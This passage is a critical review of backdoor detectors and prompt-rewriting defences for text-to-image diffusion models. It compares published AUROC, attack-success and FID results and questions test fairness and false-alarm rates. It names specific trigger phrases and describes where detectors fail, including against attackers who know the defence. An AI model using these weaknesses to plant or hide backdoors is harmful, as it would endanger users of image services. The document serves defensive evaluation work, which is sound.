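AUROC can overstate how accurate a detector's decisions are, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. On VillanDiffusion, Backdoor Sentinel set its threshold from clean prompts and misclassified 3.8 per cent of the prompts, although another threshold would have separated them perfectly. The gap was much larger for SET on IBA, where the AUROC was 92.9 per cent but the accuracy was only 64.9 per cent. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would have given an accuracy of about 85 per cent.

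Wang and colleagues also use a flagged prompt to repair the model. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, and a clean reference model shows what the pictures should look like. They then retrain the backdoored model on the part of the denoising process where the noise changed suddenly. The repair takes about three minutes on one graphics card. Averaged over four attacks, the attack success rate fell from 84.9 to 1.5 per cent, and the FID on clean prompts barely changed. One limitation is that the method needs a clean reference model, although this can be older and smaller.

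### Access and cost

The table below includes NaviT2I, a 2025 detector that masks words one at a time and measures how much the network's activations change in the first denoising step.

| Detector | What the defender must have | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention maps | 50 denoising steps |
| UFID | Pictures, a few clean prompts | Four pictures, or 200 steps |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations, clean prompts | About 7 steps, more for long prompts |
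| BlackMirror | Pictures | Five extra pictures, about three suspicious objects to check |
| SET | Control of the attention layers, 1,000 clean prompts | About 30 steps (estimate) |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Noise logs, 500 clean prompts | Almost no extra computation |

The estimate for SET assumes that it runs five steps normally and five more for each value of λ. Li and colleagues don't give a running time.

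Wang and colleagues list 8.3 steps per prompt for Backdoor Sentinel, but that is probably the average for prompts that it flags. It can pass a prompt only after checking the whole window, which covers about 30 of the 50 steps. This adds little computation, because the model has to run those steps anyway to make the picture. BlackMirror, by contrast, makes each request take about six times as much computation.

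### The same detectors in different papers

Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested three older detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1,000 COCO prompts for most attacks. The table shows AUROC in per cent. The last column gives the scores for SET in the Li rows and for Backdoor Sentinel in the Wang rows.

| Attack | Tested by | T2IShield (CDA) | UFID | NaviT2I | Own detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
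| VillanDiffusion | Li | 96.1 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | Wang | 85.9 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rickrolling | Li | 99.9 | 37.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| BadT2I | Li | 99.8 | 28.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Wang | 51.4 | 45.2 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| BadT2I, sentence | Wang | 57.8 | 60.3 | 85.8 | 95.8 |
| EvilEdit | Li | 45.0 | 49.0 | 70.8 | 83.4 |
| EvilEdit | Wang | 50.1 | 49.5 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
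| DreamBooth | Wang | 68.7 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 81.3 |
| IBA | Li | 5.5 | 13.7 | 54.9 | 92.9 |

The two papers report broadly similar results on VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit. On BadT2I, however, T2IShield is almost perfect in Li and colleagues' tests and close to guessing in Wang and colleagues'. The low score is plausible because Wang and colleagues used a patch as the target, which should leave the attention maps mostly normal. Li and colleagues may have used a different target. The choice of example prompts could also matter, because CDA relies on discriminant analysis, which normally needs both clean and triggered examples.

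T2IShield's 5.5 per cent on IBA means the detector rated triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. Reversing its outputs would give 94.5 per cent, but a defender wouldn't know to do that without having seen the attack.

Neither paper tests the other's new detector, so their averages can't show whether SET or Backdoor Sentinel is better. SET's average includes Rickrolling, which is easy for most detectors to catch, and Backdoor Sentinel's includes DreamBooth, which is hard for all of them to catch.

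### Are the EvilEdit tests fair?

Some of the low scores on EvilEdit may be due to triggers that had no effect. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, EvilEdit's triggers worked only 46.8 per cent of the time. If half the prompts in a test had triggers, a detector that flagged every working trigger and nothing else would be 73 per cent accurate, and Backdoor Sentinel's accuracy was 74 per cent. The true success rate may be higher, because the tests measured it with a ViT classifier, and such classifiers miss many animals. Failed triggers also can't explain the result for DreamBooth, where accuracy was about the same but 93 per cent of triggers worked.

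The choice of clean prompts, by contrast, could make detectors look better than they are. For EvilEdit, Wang and colleagues used 500 prompts with "beautiful dog" or "beautiful dogs" and 500 that didn't mention dogs. A program that flagged every prompt about a dog would have scored 100 per cent. Li and colleagues similarly compared 500 triggered prompts about cats with 500 random ones. A fairer test would include clean prompts that resemble the triggered ones, such as "a small dog" and "a beautiful horse", which are also necessary for testing trigger specificity.

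### Rewriting the prompt instead of judging it

A service can also rewrite every prompt to try to disrupt any trigger. Textual perturbation, a defense from 2024, replaces words with synonyms, translates the prompt into Spanish, replaces foreign look-alike letters with Latin ones, and randomly deletes, swaps or inserts characters. The random edits can change the prompt's meaning, for example by turning "cat" into "car".

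Chew and colleagues tested it on EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen". The ASR fell from 100 to 32 per cent according to GPT-4o, or to 63 per cent according to CLIP, but the FID rose from 12 to 85. Their newer method, PEPPER, reduced the ASR to 0 or 1 per cent, with an FID of 38.

PEPPER uses a language model to replace the prompt with a longer one that uses different words to describe something that looks the same. "Latte", for example, might become "beige beverage". This should take the prompt further from the trigger than a synonym would, and the extra details should weaken whatever remains of the trigger. The table shows the ASR on long prompts, as judged by GPT-4o, for seven of the nine triggers that Chew and colleagues tested.

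| Attack and trigger | No defence | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Oriya letter | 52% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 59% | 19% | 38% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 95% | 0% | 73% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 39% | 34% | 0% | 3% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 42% | 48% | 37% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 5% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
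| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

PEPPER works well against Rickrolling and Textual Inversion. The EvilEdit rows can't be used to judge any of the defences, because the attack hardly ever worked on these prompts. On short prompts, where EvilEdit always worked, PEPPER cut the ASR for "beautiful cat" to 21 per cent.

PEPPER fails mainly on the "latte coffee" trigger, where the ASR is 73 per cent on long prompts and 100 per cent on short ones. VillanDiffusion seems to respond to a wide range of descriptions of coffee. One of PEPPER's rewrites changed the phrase to "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which still describes a latte quite precisely.

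Rewriting also affects users whose prompts contain no trigger. PEPPER raised the FID on long clean prompts by 8 to 10 points for every attack. Chew and colleagues attribute the increase to small changes in style, which may be true, but FID doesn't measure whether a picture still matches the user's request. In one rewrite, a man's phone became a "handheld device", which a model could draw as a camera. BackdoorDM's clean accuracy, scored against the original prompt, would be a better test of whether pictures still match.

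Chew and colleagues also combined PEPPER with UFID and reported an ASR of zero for every short prompt. This is true with GPT-4o as the judge, but CLIP still detected the target in 30 per cent of cases for "beautiful cat". The results leave out the clean prompts that UFID would block, which were almost half of all clean prompts in the *BlackMirror* tests.

To check CLIP and GPT-4o as judges, three people labelled 200 pictures made with PEPPER. Both judges matched the majority label at least 98.5 per cent of the time. This was an easy check because PEPPER's average ASR on long prompts was about 10 per cent, so a judge that always output "no" would have matched the human labels about 90 per cent of the time.

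### The retest in BackdoorDM

Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield and textual perturbation on the text version of VillanDiffusion, with "latte coffee" as the trigger and a cat as the target. Adding their changes to the original scores gives the results below.

| Defence | MSE from the target | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 28.8 |
| T2IShield | 0.16 | 64.6 |
| Textual perturbation | 0.08 | 138.8 |

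Both defences disrupted the attack but greatly reduced picture quality. Lin and colleagues don't give the MSE of a complete miss for this model, so their results can't show how often the cat still appeared. Chew and colleagues, testing the same trigger, found that T2IShield left the ASR at 95 per cent on long prompts and 41 per cent on short ones. T2IShield's effect on this attack therefore depends heavily on the prompts or on the backdoored model.

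The T2IShield results for dogs and cats are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues list the change in each score, and the drops, including the one in clean accuracy, are as large as the original scores. Taken literally, these numbers would mean that T2IShield stopped the backdoor completely but left the model unable to draw what users asked for.

It seems unlikely that T2IShield produced this result by flagging every prompt, with each blocked picture counted as zero. In the *BlackMirror* tests, it flagged between 27 and 73 per cent of clean prompts, which is far too many but not all. Lin and colleagues also describe it as a defence that repairs the model rather than only blocking prompts.

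The repair itself could have ruined the model, but damage alone probably wouldn't reduce clean accuracy to zero, because even a badly damaged model usually draws some of the requested details. T2IShield edits the model so that the trigger means the same as an empty prompt, which is risky when the trigger contains an ordinary word such as "dog". When Wang and colleagues tested a similar editing method, UCE, on EvilEdit, the FID on clean prompts rose from 36 to 112. Chew and colleagues found that T2IShield barely changed EvilEdit's FID on long prompts, but on short prompts with the trigger "mb pen" the FID rose from 12 to 61.

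A recording error or an unexplained convention is more likely. A script that found no pictures might have recorded every score as zero, or someone might have entered the original scores in the columns for changes. The table doesn't show which happened, but a few pictures from that run would. Until someone checks them, the results are not evidence that T2IShield removes these backdoors or that it destroys the models.

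### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that a detector catches 95 per cent of triggered prompts and flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If a share π of all prompts contain a trigger, its precision is

Precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π))

On a test in which half of the prompts contain a trigger, the precision is 95 per cent. Suppose a real service receives a million prompts and one in 10,000 contains a trigger.

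| | Half-and-half test of 1,000 prompts | Service with a million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 500 | 100 |
| Triggers caught | 475 | 95 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49,995 |
| **Precision** | **95%** | **0.19%** |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but on the real service only about one alarm in 530 is genuine. With BlackMirror's average rates, the figure would be about one in 1,600.

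The ratio of triggered to clean prompts can also distort published results. In the *BlackMirror* tests, T2IShield flagged 62.9 per cent of prompts with the personalization trigger and 66.7 per cent of clean ones, which is slightly worse than chance. Its precision was 68.8 per cent because the test seems to have used 35 triggered prompts and 15 clean ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision would have been 48.5 per cent.

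Half of the alarms on the real service would be genuine only if the false alarm rate fell to about one in 10,500. Showing that the rate is that low would take roughly 30,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each used about 500 clean prompts per attack, so even with no false alarms they could only have shown that the rate was below about 0.6 per cent.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the service responds to them. Blocking 5 per cent of innocent requests would annoy many customers, but rewriting those prompts with PEPPER might be acceptable. BlackMirror also identifies the suspicious object. If its false alarms involved many different objects and the genuine ones all involved zebras, an auditor could find the backdoor by counting objects over thousands of alarms, even if most of the alarms were false.

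### Lessons from 183 earlier papers

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Over 73 per cent used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small pictures, and only about 20 per cent used the much harder ImageNet-1K. Most tests relied on simple, visible triggers, and papers almost never reported running time or memory. When Abad and colleagues retested a selection of defences in over 3,000 experiments, many did much worse on harder data than their original papers suggested.

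The review mainly covers classifiers, and its experiments use only classifiers. Its criticism of attacks that change training labels doesn't transfer well to text triggers, because attackers who use EvilEdit or Rickrolling edit or retrain the model directly.

The problem of easy test cases also arises here, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 play much the same role as CIFAR-10 does for classifiers. When Wang and colleagues repeated four of their attacks on the larger SDXL, Backdoor Sentinel's average AUROC fell from 88.6 to 82.5 per cent. On Stable Diffusion 3, they tested only the BadT2I attack. Backdoor Sentinel scored 87.6 per cent after they adapted it to the new design, while NaviT2I did no better than guessing.

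Abad and colleagues also found that researchers rarely test defences against attackers who know how the defence works. When Wang and colleagues ran such tests, detection became less accurate, but the attackers' models produced much worse pictures.

The review also criticises papers for reporting too little about how defences behave when there is no attack. The main tests of BlackMirror, SET and Backdoor Sentinel include clean prompts, but only on backdoored models. Most downloaded models are presumably clean, and a detector could have a different false alarm rate on those. Testing the detectors with the same clean prompts on an untouched copy of Stable Diffusion would measure that rate.
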